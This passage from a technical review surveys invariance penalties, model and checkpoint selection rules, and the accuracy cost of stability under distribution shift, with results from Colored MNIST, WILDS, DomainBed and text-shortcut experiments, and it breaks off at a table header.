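- C: loss 0.38, penalty 0

No model is worse than another on both criteria, so all three are Pareto optimal. But minimising loss + λ × penalty selects A when λ is below 1.8 and C when λ is above 1.8. It never selects B, even though B may be the best compromise.

Chen and colleagues avoid fixed weights by training in two phases. They first minimise the average loss as usual. They then use an existing multi-objective solver to recalculate the weights at each step, bringing the average loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the variance towards a chosen balance. The preferences for that balance are usually 1, 10¹⁰ and 10¹² respectively.

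They tested the method on Colored MNIST and on the modified version where shape predicts the correct label 90% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 17.1 | 73.3 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 | 76.8 |
| V-REx | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Both penalties, fixed weights | 65.8 | 81.6 |
| Both penalties, Pareto training | 69.2 | 83.7 |
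| Best possible | 75 | 90 |

Pareto training was clearly better than IRMv1 on the modified task, but it beat V-REx by less than one point on both tasks, a difference within the variation between runs. Most of the improvement over IRMv1 therefore seems to come from the variance penalty.

The differences were larger on six datasets from WILDS, the benchmark of naturally occurring shifts. All figures are percentages except the correlations for PovertyMap.

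| Dataset and measure | Average-loss | Worst-group | IRMv1 | V-REx | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 70.3 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 71.5 | 74.0 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 70.0 | 66.3 | 64.9 | 75.2 |
| FMoW, worst-group accuracy | 32.3 | 30.8 | 30.0 | 27.2 | 35.5 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 30.8 | 23.8 | 15.1 | 27.6 | 27.9 |
| PovertyMap, worst correlation | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
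| RxRx1, accuracy | 29.9 | 23.0 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 28.8 |

V-REx did worse than average-loss training on four of the six datasets, and its accuracy on RxRx1 (cell images) fell by three quarters. Its small gain on Camelyon17 (tissue images) is much less than the variation of six to eight points between runs. It clearly helped only on CivilComments (online comments).

Pareto training beat average-loss training on four datasets and avoided the collapse on RxRx1. It also beat fixed weights for the same two penalties on every dataset, by 0.1 to 7 points. This is the strongest evidence here that some of the trouble with invariance penalties comes from how they are optimised. LISA, which augments the training data instead of penalising differences in risk, had the second-best average rank, after Pareto training.

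### Extrapolated penalties

IRMv1 has a further problem with large networks, which can reach a very low loss in every training environment. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the risks add up to at most δ, the squared derivative that IRMv1 penalises is at most 2Lδ in each environment, where L measures how fast the derivative can change. When the environments are similar enough for a shortcut to achieve a low loss in all of them, the penalty is therefore also small and does little to discourage the shortcut.

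Their remedy is to extrapolate the penalty in the way that Krueger and colleagues extrapolate the risk. This requires a quantity that averages over examples, so they square the derivative for each example before taking the average:

Jₑ = E[(dℓ(wφ(X), Y)/dw at w = 1)²].

They then replace the IRMv1 penalty with one of two alternatives. The first is the worst weighted average of the Jₑ, with negative weights allowed down to a limit. The second resembles V-REx, with γ controlling the weight on the variance:

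Σₑ Jₑ + γ Var(J₁, …, Jₘ).

Yoshida and Slavakis report that the new penalties consistently beat existing variants of IRM in both accuracy and calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) on simulated data and four image datasets. Adding the penalties to other variants of IRM also improved those variants.

The change creates a problem when labels are noisy. In the first simplified Colored MNIST, the ideal prediction is 0.5 × shape. The original IRMv1 penalty is zero for that prediction because the derivatives for correct and incorrect labels cancel. The new Jₑ squares the derivatives before they can cancel, so it equals 0.19 in both environments. A model that always predicts 0 has a Jₑ of 0. The variance term is zero for both models, but minimising the sum of the Jₑ pushes the stable model towards a useless constant. For squared error, Jₑ also approaches zero when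 a network memorises its training data, so it probably still matters when the penalty is applied during training.

### Which penalties remove a shortcut completely

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, offer an explanation for why methods with similar aims respond so differently to a stronger penalty. They study models in which a feature's influence on the prediction is the product of two parameters, as in a very simple two-layer network. For small parameters, some penalties grow with the square of the parameters and others with the fourth power. In their basic model, training leaves a feature with the influence

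[s − √(μ(μ + λ₂g))] / (c + λ₄g), or zero if the numerator is negative.

Here s is how strongly the feature relates to the label, g is how much the feature differs between environments, μ is the weight decay (a standard penalty on large parameters), and c is the curvature of the loss. λ₂ and λ₄ are the weights on a quadratic penalty and a fourth-power penalty, respectively.

Suppose s is 0.5, μ is 0.1, and c and g are both 1. Without a penalty, the feature's influence is 0.40. A quadratic penalty reduces it to zero at λ₂ = 2.4, while a fourth-power penalty of the same weight reduces it to 0.12. Raising λ₄ reduces the influence further but never to zero.

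V-REx behaves mainly like a fourth-power penalty, which matches the gradual decline of the colour coefficient in the simplified Colored MNIST. Quadratic penalties, such as one that matches average features across environments, can remove a shortcut at a finite penalty weight. They also remove a stable feature if it differs too much between environments relative to its usefulness. Developers need a range of penalty weights that removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature, but such a range may not exist.

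Experiments on small linear and non-linear networks agreed with the theory. V-REx weakened the shortcut smoothly, worst-group training weakened it but levelled off above zero, and IRMv1 sometimes strengthened it as the penalty rose and then dropped it abruptly. Increasing the penalty damaged the stable features earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192.

Wang and colleagues also tested a case like the staining example, in which two features are each unstable but their combination is stable. A penalty built from exact knowledge of how the features vary together removed a separate shortcut and kept the combination. Existing methods without that knowledge did not consistently remove the shortcut and keep the combination.

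These controlled experiments use artificial shifts, so they explain how the methods behave but don't show how often they help on real data. *RMBRec* (2026) applies a variance penalty in a recommendation system, treating different kinds of user behaviour as environments. It compares three invariance penalties and adopts the variance penalty because it performed best overall and was more stable than IRMv1. This comparison does not measure how much the variance penalty adds to average-loss training.

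## Selecting among trained models, checkpoints and settings

Developers often run one training method with different settings, such as the learning rate or the weight on a penalty, and save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at intervals during each run. They can use a stability criterion to choose among these candidates without changing the training. Methods such as V-REx also need a selection rule, because developers have to set the penalty weight.

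### Three ways to choose

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, complained that some papers did not explain how they had chosen their settings, which left open the possibility that they had used the test data. They argued that a training method without a selection rule is incomplete. To compare methods fairly, they built DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets, and tried 20 random settings for each method with three ways of choosing among them:

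- Pooled validation, which assumes that new environments resemble the old ones.
- Leave-one-environment-out validation, which assumes that old and new environments come from the same population. Developers then retrain with the winning settings on all the training environments.
- Validation on labelled examples from the test environment, known as oracle selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark, but it indicates how much the other two miss.

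The study trained 45,900 networks. The table gives accuracy in the test environments, in per cent, averaged over the datasets.

| Way of choosing | Average-loss training | Best of eight other methods | Average-loss training, without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0 | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 63.8 | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| Test environment (oracle) | 68.9 | 69.4 | 70.7 |

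No method beat average-loss training by more than one point under any of the selection methods. Leave-one-environment-out validation resembles the real task more closely than pooled validation, but it did worse. Most of that gap comes from Colored MNIST, where the accuracy of average-loss training fell from 52.0% with pooled validation to 34.2% with leave-one-environment-out validation. DomainBed's version of the dataset has three environments. With one held out for testing and another for validation, each model trains on only one, which isn't enough to show that colour is unreliable. On the other six datasets the gap is only 0.8 points.

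Oracle selection raised the accuracy of average-loss training by about two points. For invariant risk minimisation on Colored MNIST, it raised accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2%. The 20 settings therefore included good ones, but neither of the usable rules selected them.

### Where pooled validation fails

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) measured the same failure on a version of Colored MNIST with a reversed test environment. The model with the best validation accuracy scored 85.4% in the training environments and 11.0% in the test environment. *Fishr* (2021), a paper on another invariance penalty, attributes such failures to colour being the better predictor in training. It also says that pooled validation tends to favour low penalty weights, and concludes that choosing on the test environment is more realistic in practice. That seems right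 only for developers who can label data from the new environment, and they could also train on those data.

Another option is to validate on a third environment, used neither for training nor for the final test. *OoD-Bench* (2021) does this partly because leave-one-environment-out validation multiplies the number of training runs and, with two environments, leaves each run with far fewer examples. The result then depends heavily on which third environment is chosen. Lewis, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*, trained on red and blue digits, validated on purple ones and tested on green ones. For every method they tried, many combinations of settings had higher accuracy than the one their criterion selected. Purple is a mixture of the two training colours, so the purple digits may have been too similar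 to the training digits to predict performance on green ones.

Developers who have unlabelled inputs from the new environment can reweight their validation examples. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes importance-weighted cross-validation, which multiplies each validation loss by the ratio of the input's density in the new environment to its density in the old data. If blurred scans make up 10% of the validation data and 30% of scans at the new hospital, each blurred scan counts three times. The correction works for covariate shift, but not for a shortcut whose relation to the label reverses.

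### Early attempts to reward low spread

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed selecting models with high validation accuracy and low variation in their features. For a feature φ, they define two quantities:

- Variation is the largest distance between the distributions of φ in any two environments, comparing examples with the same label.
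- Informativeness is the distance between the distributions of φ for two different labels, taken in the environment where it is smallest and averaged over pairs of labels.

Total variation is one suitable distance. For a feature with two values, it is the difference between the probabilities of one value under the two distributions. In the training environments of Colored MNIST, colour has a variation of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and an informativeness of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while shape has a variation of 0 and an informativeness of 0.5. A constant feature scores 0 on both, so Ye and colleagues require informativeness as well as low variation.

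Their guarantee depends on an expansion function, which limits how much an informative feature's variation can grow when environments are added. Including the test environment raises colour's variation from 0.1 to 0.8, so the function must allow at least that much growth. If colour had been equally reliable in both training environments, its variation there would have been 0, and no expansion function could have allowed that increase. Developers can't determine the function from the training environments alone. Ye and colleagues nevertheless report that their criterion selected more accurate models than the baselines on standard benchmarks.

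Zaveri began with a simpler criterion, the mixture of mean and minimum accuracy in leave-one-environment-out validation. The first experiment used PACS and product reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. For each held-out environment, a search procedure tried 100 settings, and Zaveri repeated the search ten times. The table compares the mixture with pooled validation under the main search procedure, with 95% intervals. Positive differences favour the mixture.

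| Weight on the minimum | PACS | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5 | −0.12 points (−1.03 to +0.83) | −0.34 points (−0.65 to −0.05) |
| w = 0.25 | +0.31 points (−0.70 to +1.43) | −0.41 points (−0.74 to −0.10) |

The mixture did slightly worse on reviews at both weights. The gain on PACS at w = 0.25 came mainly from sketches and appeared in only four of the ten repetitions. With w = 0.5, the mixture made almost no difference even in the worst environment, where extra weight on the minimum should help. Mean accuracy there was 53.0% against 52.9% on PACS, and 79.85% for both rules on reviews. The mixture also required three times as many training runs per setting.

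### A rule fixed before the test

Zaveri's second study evaluated the shortlist rule described earlier, and is the most direct test of an SD penalty for choosing settings. It used a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, with most layers fixed and the rest trained for 200 steps. For each held-out environment, or target, the procedure was as follows:

1. Split every other environment into training examples (80%) and validation examples (20%).
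2. Train with 64 combinations of six settings, such as learning rate, weight decay and dropout. Keep the 16 combinations with the highest pooled validation accuracy.
3. Retrain with those 16, leaving out each remaining environment in turn, and score each model on the environment left out.
4. Choose the combination with the highest mean minus one SD.
5. Retrain with this choice and with the winner of pooled validation, using all the data from the non-target environments, and compare the two on the target.

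Accuracy here means balanced accuracy. Zaveri developed the rule on VLCS and Office-Home, a collection of pictures of household objects in four styles, and measured all 64 combinations on each of the eight targets these datasets provide. The next table shows how well three criteria predicted the results. The rank correlation is 1 when a criterion puts the 64 combinations in exactly the right order. Regret is the gap in target accuracy between the combination a criterion selects and the best of the 64.

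| Criterion | Rank correlation, VLCS | Rank correlation, Office-Home | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 0.806 | 0.941 | 0.943 points |
| Leave-one-environment-out mean | 0.668 | 0.980 | 2.063 points |
| Leave-one-environment-out mean minus SD | 0.524 | 0.969 | 1.161 points |

Subtracting the SD lowered the rank correlation on both datasets but nearly halved the regret. This is possible because a criterion can misorder the mediocre combinations and still rank a good one first. The lower regret is some evidence for the penalty within leave-one-environment-out validation, but pooled validation still had the lowest regret, and there were only eight targets.

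Zaveri then settled on the rule before training or testing anything on two new datasets. TerraIncognita contains camera-trap photographs from four locations, and SVIRO contains images of the rear seats of ten car models.

| Dataset | Targets | Mean gain over pooled validation | Wins and losses | Lowest accuracy on any target, pooled validation | Lowest accuracy, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
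| TerraIncognita | 4 | +0.444 points | 2 and 2 | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| SVIRO | 10 | −0.251 points | 3 and 7 | 84.3% | 85.3% |

With equal weight on the two datasets, the average gain was +0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. A plain average over the 14 targets gives −0.05 points, so the sign of the result depends on the weighting. There were five wins and nine losses across the targets, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 42% of the time if wins and losses were equally likely. The interval allows a gain or loss of more than half a point, so the experiment doesn't show that the rules are equally good.

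The lowest accuracy rose by about a point in both datasets, the kind of benefit an SD penalty should bring. But each figure is based on one or two targets, and the rule also caused the largest single change, a loss of 4.3 points on one car model.

In all 14 cases, the rule's choice had a higher mean minus SD than the winner of pooled validation. It could not have scored lower, because the rule took the highest score from a shortlist that always included the pooled winner. Only five of the 14 choices did better than the pooled winner on the target, so a higher selection score is not evidence that the selection worked.

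Much of the uncertainty comes from the training seed. Across runs that differed only in seed, the SD was typically 2.3 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 on SVIRO. Each comparison averaged five seeds, so if the runs are independent, seed variation alone gives the difference between two choices a standard error of about 1.4 points on TerraIncognita and 0.7 on SVIRO. Only two of the 14 differences are more than twice this standard error, one a gain and the other a loss. In 11 of the 14 comparisons, each choice did better than the other on at least one seed.

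Afterwards, Zaveri noticed that the rule had won five times and lost three when its choice ranked between second and eighth in pooled validation, but lost all six times when its choice ranked lower. Excluding the lower-ranked choices did not help, since across all four datasets a shortlist of eight did 0.37 points worse than pooled validation, while the original shortlist of 16 did 0.09 points better. Shortening the list changes which combination the rule picks, so the earlier wins did not carry over. None of the nine stability rules in this later comparison reliably beat pooled validation. When Zaveri chose a rule using three datasets and tested it on the fourth, the rule lost an average of 0.43 points.

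### Possible explanations

Zaveri suggests several explanations, but the experiments do not separate them:

- The differences between the available environments may not resemble the difference that matters in the new one.
- Each model in leave-one-environment-out validation trains on one environment fewer than the final model, so different settings may suit it.
- The minimum and the SD are noisy, and picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky candidates.
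- A criterion may separate bad settings from good ones but fail to order the few best.

If the second explanation is right, there should be more trouble on TerraIncognita, where the inner models trained on two environments instead of three, than on SVIRO, where they trained on eight instead of nine. The SD should also be noisier with three scores than with nine. There was in fact more trouble on SVIRO, but the datasets differ in too many ways for this to be strong evidence.

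Pooled validation also left little room for improvement, because a perfect choice among the 64 combinations would have scored only 0.943 points higher on average across the eight development targets. The candidates shared a pretrained network and differed only in how its last layers were trained, so they may have relied on much the same features. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the colour rule and the shape rule differ by 65 points in the test environment. Zaveri's result is good evidence about routine tuning of settings, but much weaker evidence about choosing between a model that relies on a strong shortcut and one that does not.

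### Choosing a checkpoint by calibration

Checkpoints from one run often have almost the same validation accuracy, so a second criterion can decide between them at little cost. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, used calibration for this purpose instead of spread. Their rule works in three steps:

1. Compute validation accuracy in each training environment, take the average, and keep the checkpoints within 0.5 percentage points of the best.
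2. Compute each remaining checkpoint's log loss and its calibration error for each class. Rescale both so that the best remaining checkpoint gets 0 and the worst gets 1.
3. Take the larger of the two rescaled errors for each checkpoint, and choose the checkpoint where it is smallest.

Suppose that three checkpoints pass the first step, with log losses of 1.00, 1.04 and 1.10 and calibration errors of 0.030, 0.022 and 0.020. The rescaled pairs are (0, 1), (0.4, 0.2) and (1, 0). The larger errors in each pair are 1, 0.4 and 1, so the rule selects the second checkpoint, which is decent on both measures.

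Liu and colleagues set the accuracy tolerance and chose the measures using PACS, then applied them to 360 runs on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. The runs covered five training methods, including average-loss training, invariant risk minimisation and V-REx, and each run had 51 checkpoints. Compared with choosing by accuracy alone, the rule lowered mean log loss in the test environments by 0.030 and also lowered both measures of calibration error. Mean accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.50.

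The rule made some bad choices that the average does not show. Across all 540 runs, including those on PACS, it reduced accuracy in the test environment in 118 runs, and by at least one point in 76 of those. The 0.5-point tolerance limits accuracy loss only on the validation data.

Simpler or other remedies sometimes helped more than changing the rule for selecting checkpoints. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a single fitted number, reduced one calibration error from 5.58 to 5.00 on a scale of 100. Choosing a different checkpoint reduced it only to 5.48, and after temperature scaling the two selection rules performed almost equally. In a separate set of OfficeHome runs, averaging the weights of several checkpoints gave 62.6% accuracy, compared with 61.0% for the new rule and 60.9% for choosing by accuracy.

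### What a second criterion needs

When Liu and colleagues dropped the accuracy requirement and chose the OfficeHome checkpoint with the lowest calibration error, they got step 0, before any training on the task, in 94% or 96% of runs, depending on how they measured the error. Accuracy in the test environments fell from 60.9% to about 2%. An untrained classifier gives each of OfficeHome's 65 classes a probability of roughly 1/65 and is right about that often, so its calibration error is low even though its probabilities don't help identify the class.

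Spread has the same weakness, as the constant guess in the hospital example showed. Almost every training run starts with a checkpoint that makes this kind of guess. Log loss is safer because it also penalises uninformative predictions. Selecting by log loss without an accuracy requirement still gave 60.4% on OfficeHome.

Among checkpoints within 0.5 points of the best validation accuracy, differences in validation accuracy barely predicted test accuracy. The rank correlation between the two was −0.05 on OfficeHome, 0.14 on PACS and 0.07 on TerraIncognita. Choosing a checkpoint a fraction of a point below the best therefore sacrificed almost no test accuracy on average.

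The second criterion is also useful only if checkpoints that rank well on it in the training environments tend to rank well in the new environment. For the combined measure of log loss and calibration, the rank correlation between training and test environments was 0.51 on OfficeHome but only 0.09 on PACS and 0.11 on TerraIncognita. Where this correlation is near zero, ranking by the second criterion is little better than choosing at random among the checkpoints that pass the first step.

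A tight tolerance can also exclude the candidate that developers want. In Colored MNIST, the shape rule is ten points less accurate in training than the colour rule, so a tolerance of 0.5 points would exclude it. Wald and colleagues studied this trade-off by varying the accuracy floor in their earlier selection rule, which also combines a floor with calibration. Their rule averages the calibration errors from each environment, which makes it sensitive to instability. A colour rule fitted to the pooled data looks perfectly calibrated on the pool, but its confidence is off by five points in each training environment. The shape rule is perfectly calibrated in both, so calibration would favour it if the accuracy floor is low enough to include it.

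No selection rule can choose the right checkpoint for every new environment. Liu and colleagues prove this with two checkpoints that give different labels to the same input. One possible new environment contains only that input with the first checkpoint's label, and another contains only that input with the second checkpoint's label. The rule has the same data in both cases, so no rule can choose correctly in both. Any claim that a selection rule works must therefore rest on assumptions about which new environments are likely.

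### Reporting the spread

The spread of accuracy across test environments is worth reporting even when it does not determine which model is chosen. Song and colleagues argue for reporting it in their paper proposing DGSAM, a training method that looks for weights where small changes do not greatly raise the loss in any one environment. On TerraIncognita, DGSAM and SWAD, which averages weights along a training run, had nearly the same average accuracy (49.9% and 50.0%), but their SDs across test environments were 6.9 and 7.9 points.

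Results for each environment are even more informative. On PACS, DGSAM raised average accuracy from 85.5% under average-loss training to 88.5% and lowered the SD from 7.0 to 5.2 points. It did slightly worse on photographs, the easiest environment, and better on the other three. Another method, SAGM, raised the average to 86.6%, but its SD was 7.2 points because it improved accuracy little or not at all in the two hardest environments. A user with mostly photographs might reasonably rank these methods differently from a user with mostly sketches.

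In the same results, V-REx had a mean SD of 10.4 points across all five benchmarks, compared with 11.4 for average-loss training. Most of that difference came from DomainNet, where V-REx was also nearly nine points less accurate. On the other four benchmarks its mean SD was 9.2 points, compared with 9.4, so V-REx's penalty for unequal risks in training hardly changed the spread over new environments.

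Developers comparing several models should also report whether the ranking changes between datasets. Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, trained 11 pretrained image networks to classify frames from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera. The training data, Kvasir-Capsule, came from a Norwegian hospital. The networks' ranking on those data agreed substantially with their ranking on a German dataset but only weakly with their ranking on test images from Delhi. This may be partly because the German data include images from the same model of camera as the Norwegian data. The best network on the Norwegian data was also the best on one outside dataset but ranked in the middle on the other. A test on only one outside dataset could therefore have supported choosing that network or cast doubt on it, depending on which dataset was used.

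### Testing a selection rule

Selection rules need untouched environments for testing, just as the settings in the perovskite study did. The following procedure builds on Zaveri's design, which keeps whole datasets untouched:

1. Divide whole datasets into a development group and an untouched group. On the development group, measure every candidate in every target environment and revise the rule freely.
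2. Write down the final rule, including λ, the type of SD, any shortlist or accuracy floor, and how to break ties. Also write down the size of gain that would justify using it.
3. In the untouched group, hold out one environment at a time. Apply the new rule and pooled validation to the same candidates, using only the other environments.
4. If the rule uses a shortlist, add a control that chooses at random from that shortlist. This shows whether the stability score contributes anything beyond the shortlist itself.
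5. Retrain the selected candidates with several matched seeds and test them in the held-out environment.
6. Average over seeds first, then over environments, then over datasets. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling environments, since extra seeds do not create extra environments.
7. Report the result for every environment, including the worst one, and the number of training runs that each rule needed.

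For checkpoints, the fifth step changes because the selected checkpoint already exists and retraining would produce a different one. Developers should test the selected checkpoint directly and repeat the whole training run and selection with new seeds. In Liu and colleagues' tests on PACS, choosing at random among eligible checkpoints gave a mean log loss of 0.808, compared with 0.773 for their rule and 0.779 for choosing by accuracy, so ranking the checkpoints helped somewhat there.

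Including untouched environments at different distances from the training data also helps. A selection rule might work under a moderate shift but fail under a large one, and a single average would hide that. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* tunes every method on the original data and measures how the results change as the shift grows.

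The comparison should also account for the number of training runs. Zaveri's rule needed 4,896 runs for leave-one-environment-out validation on top of the 2,688 for pooled validation, nearly tripling the total used for selection. Those extra runs could instead have gone toward testing more settings or using more seeds with pooled validation.

Detecting small gains requires many environments. The 14 differences between Zaveri's rule and pooled validation had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If future differences varied as much and were independent, a study would need about 21 untouched environments for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one point at the 5% level, and about 84 for a gain of half a point. Targets within a dataset share most of their training data, so the numbers needed are probably higher.

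## What stability costs in average accuracy and when the cost is repaid

Dropping an unstable feature usually lowers accuracy on familiar data, because the feature helps predict the label as long as the relation between them holds. In Colored MNIST, switching from the colour rule to the shape rule lowers accuracy by 10 points in the training environments and raises it by 65 points in the test environment. The better choice depends on how often the model will be used in conditions like those in the test environment.

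Suppose a share r of future cases come from the reversed environment and the rest from familiar ones. Switching to the stable rule changes overall accuracy by

r × gain − (1 − r) × cost,

so the two rules break even when

r = cost / (cost + gain).

For Colored MNIST, the break-even share is 10/75, or about 13%. If errors in the reversed environment do k times as much harm as errors elsewhere, the gain is multiplied by k. With k = 3, the break-even share falls to about 5%.

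### When stability costs nothing

Using only stable features doesn't lower average accuracy if they are enough to make the most accurate decisions. When shape and colour are the only features, the most accurate rule follows whichever predicts the label better. In the modified Colored MNIST, that feature is shape, so ignoring colour changes no decisions and only raises log loss slightly.

Dropping a feature also doesn't reduce average accuracy if the feature only added noise. A linear regression with 100 training examples and 20 irrelevant, normally distributed inputs fits chance patterns, so its expected squared error on new data is about a quarter higher than the unavoidable noise. Dropping those inputs lowers the expected error in every environment.

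Changing the type of model can sometimes improve both average and shifted accuracy. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained models to learn what inputs of each class look like, then assigned each new input to the class that made it most probable. Such a model has to learn about the whole input, so learning a shortcut isn't enough. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of average-loss training, in per cent. "Shifted" means accuracy in a new hospital for Camelyon17 and in the worst group for the others.

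| Benchmark | Familiar, average-loss | Familiar, generative | Shifted, average-loss | Shifted, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

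The generative models did better under all five shifts and on three of the five familiar test sets. On CivilComments, though, they lost 10.8 points in familiar conditions and gained 8.1 in the worst group. The models compared also differed in architecture as well as training objective. The comparison shows that robustness and familiar accuracy need not conflict, but it doesn't show that penalizing instability would leave familiar accuracy unharmed.

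### Three kinds of shortcut in text

The text experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues give the clearest measurements of how much an invariance penalty hurts and helps. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers. They kept DistilBERT fixed and trained only a linear layer on top, once with average-loss training and once with the IRMv1 penalty at λ = 100. The two versions therefore had the same features and differed only in the training objective.

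The experiments covered three datasets: Amazon book reviews (helpful or not), AG News articles (four topics) and IMDB plot descriptions (thriller or romance). In each dataset, Grunenwald and colleagues created a shortcut in three ways:

- Label-generated: they inserted a word that depends on the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of". The word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. They also flipped 20% of the training labels so that the rest of the text would not be too strong a competitor.
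- Confounding: a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported the hidden variable 1% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and always in the test.
- Selection bias: they inserted nothing, but chose examples so that an existing property of the text went with the label 70% or 90% of the time in training and never in the test. The property was the star rating for Amazon and the length of the text for the other two datasets.

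The next table shows accuracy in per cent without and with the penalty, averaged over three seeds, and the break-even share calculated from it.

| Shortcut | Dataset | Familiar conditions | Shortcut reversed | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 81.4 → 75.8 | 11.7 → 67.2 | 9.2% |
| Label-generated | AG News | 81.0 → 76.9 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 9.7% |
| Label-generated | IMDB | 81.2 → 79.0 | 14.7 → 72.8 | 3.6% |
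| Confounding | Amazon | 86.9 → 83.3 | 50.1 → 63.8 | 20.8% |
| Confounding | AG News | 86.2 → 74.5 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 20.5% |
| Confounding | IMDB | 74.0 → 71.8 | 62.2 → 69.1 | 24.2% |
| Selection bias | Amazon | 84.3 → 78.8 | 54.4 → 72.1 | 23.7% |
| Selection bias | AG News | 92.6 → 88.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 36.0% |
| Selection bias | IMDB | 79.4 → 71.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 | 13.7% |

The penalty lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points in familiar conditions and raised it by 6.9 to 58.1 points under reversal. The break-even share depends on both the loss and the gain. On IMDB, the penalty lowered accuracy by 2.2 points under both the label-generated shortcut and confounding, but the break-even shares were 3.6% and 24.2% because the gain was much larger with the shortcut. The highest share, 36%, was for AG News with selection bias. The articles' words identify the topic well, so average-loss training still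 scored 75.6% when length was misleading, which left less room for improvement.

Full reversal is an extreme test, since few real shortcuts go from usually right to always wrong. Because accuracy on a mixture of examples is a weighted average, the table also allows a rough estimate of the effect of milder shifts. Suppose that the label-generated word is right 80% of the time in familiar data, the average of the two training environments, and that the reversed test differs only in the word. Accuracy is then the same with and without the penalty when the word's reliability falls to about 73% on Amazon, 72% on AG News or 77% on IMDB. If the word became pure noise, right half the time, the penalty would raise accuracy by about 17 points on Amazon and 20 on IMDB.

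### How far to trust these figures

Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 because it gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on reversed tests in 31 of 48 comparisons. A developer without reversed data couldn't choose λ this way. The choice made little difference for label-generated shortcuts. On Amazon, λ = 50 still gave 63.5% accuracy in the search, against 11.2% without a penalty. The choice mattered more on AG News with selection bias and 20% label noise, where raising λ from 100 to 125 reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 61.2%.

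The confounding results are the least reliable. In the same search, average-loss training beat λ = 100 in all 12 confounding comparisons, by 2.3 to 5.4 points, although according to the paper's text the penalised models consistently did better. The search averaged over several shortcut strengths, which may explain part of the disagreement with the main results. According to the appendix, the reversed confounding test used labels without the hidden variable's influence, so the familiar and reversed figures refer to different labels and their break-even shares are hard to interpret.

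Unreliable training labels increase the benefit under reversal. In the search on Amazon with a label-generated shortcut, average-loss training scored 41.2% with clean training labels and 6.1% with a quarter of them flipped. The penalised model scored about 67% in both cases. Flipping labels weakens the text's relation to the label but not the inserted word's, so average-loss training relies more on the word.

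Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the gap between the training environments while keeping the average strength of the shortcut fixed. For two of the three mechanisms the average was 85%, so a gap of 20 points meant strengths of 75% and 95%. The penalty often began to work at a small gap, and accuracy under reversal tended to rise further as the gap widened. (For confounding, the widest gaps in the stated range would require a negative probability, so that curve is less informative.) The break-even shares above apply to environments that differ about as much as those used to calculate them. The penalty would help less if the environments were more similar.

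### Gender in biographies

Unlike the inserted words, the association between gender and profession occurs naturally in real biographies. Grunenwald and colleagues paired a profession held mostly by men with one held mostly by women, and trained models on the two environments described earlier. In the test, every person had the less typical gender for their profession.

Across ten pairs of professions, the penalty raised average accuracy from 43.35% to 78.78%. The gain was largest where the professions were hard to tell apart by other means. Accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3% for the five pairs with the most similar biographies, and from 58.4% to 85.3% for the five least similar pairs. The penalty helped on every pair, but it didn't always produce a usable classifier. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to only 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

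The comparison covers only the reversed test, so these results show the accuracy gained there but not the accuracy lost in familiar conditions, and a break-even share can't be calculated. Grunenwald and colleagues also made the shortcut unusually attractive by reversing the association completely and flipping a quarter of the training labels. Without the flipped labels, the words people use about their work would have dominated. In a supplementary test with six professions and one seed, average-loss training kept 70.6% accuracy under reversal, compared with 89.7% in familiar conditions. Gender seems to have been a weaker shortcut when the professions differed more.

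### Actor names and the strength of the penalty

The film-review experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues, described earlier, shows that a larger penalty can lose more accuracy than it gains. An actor's name was inserted in 5% of the training reviews. The name always matched the verdict in one environment and matched it 85% of the time in the other. The table gives accuracy over three test versions of each review (unchanged, with a matching name and with a misleading name) and the number of points by which accuracy fell from the unchanged version to the misleading one.

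| Penalty weight | Accuracy, three versions together | Average loss from a misleading name | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
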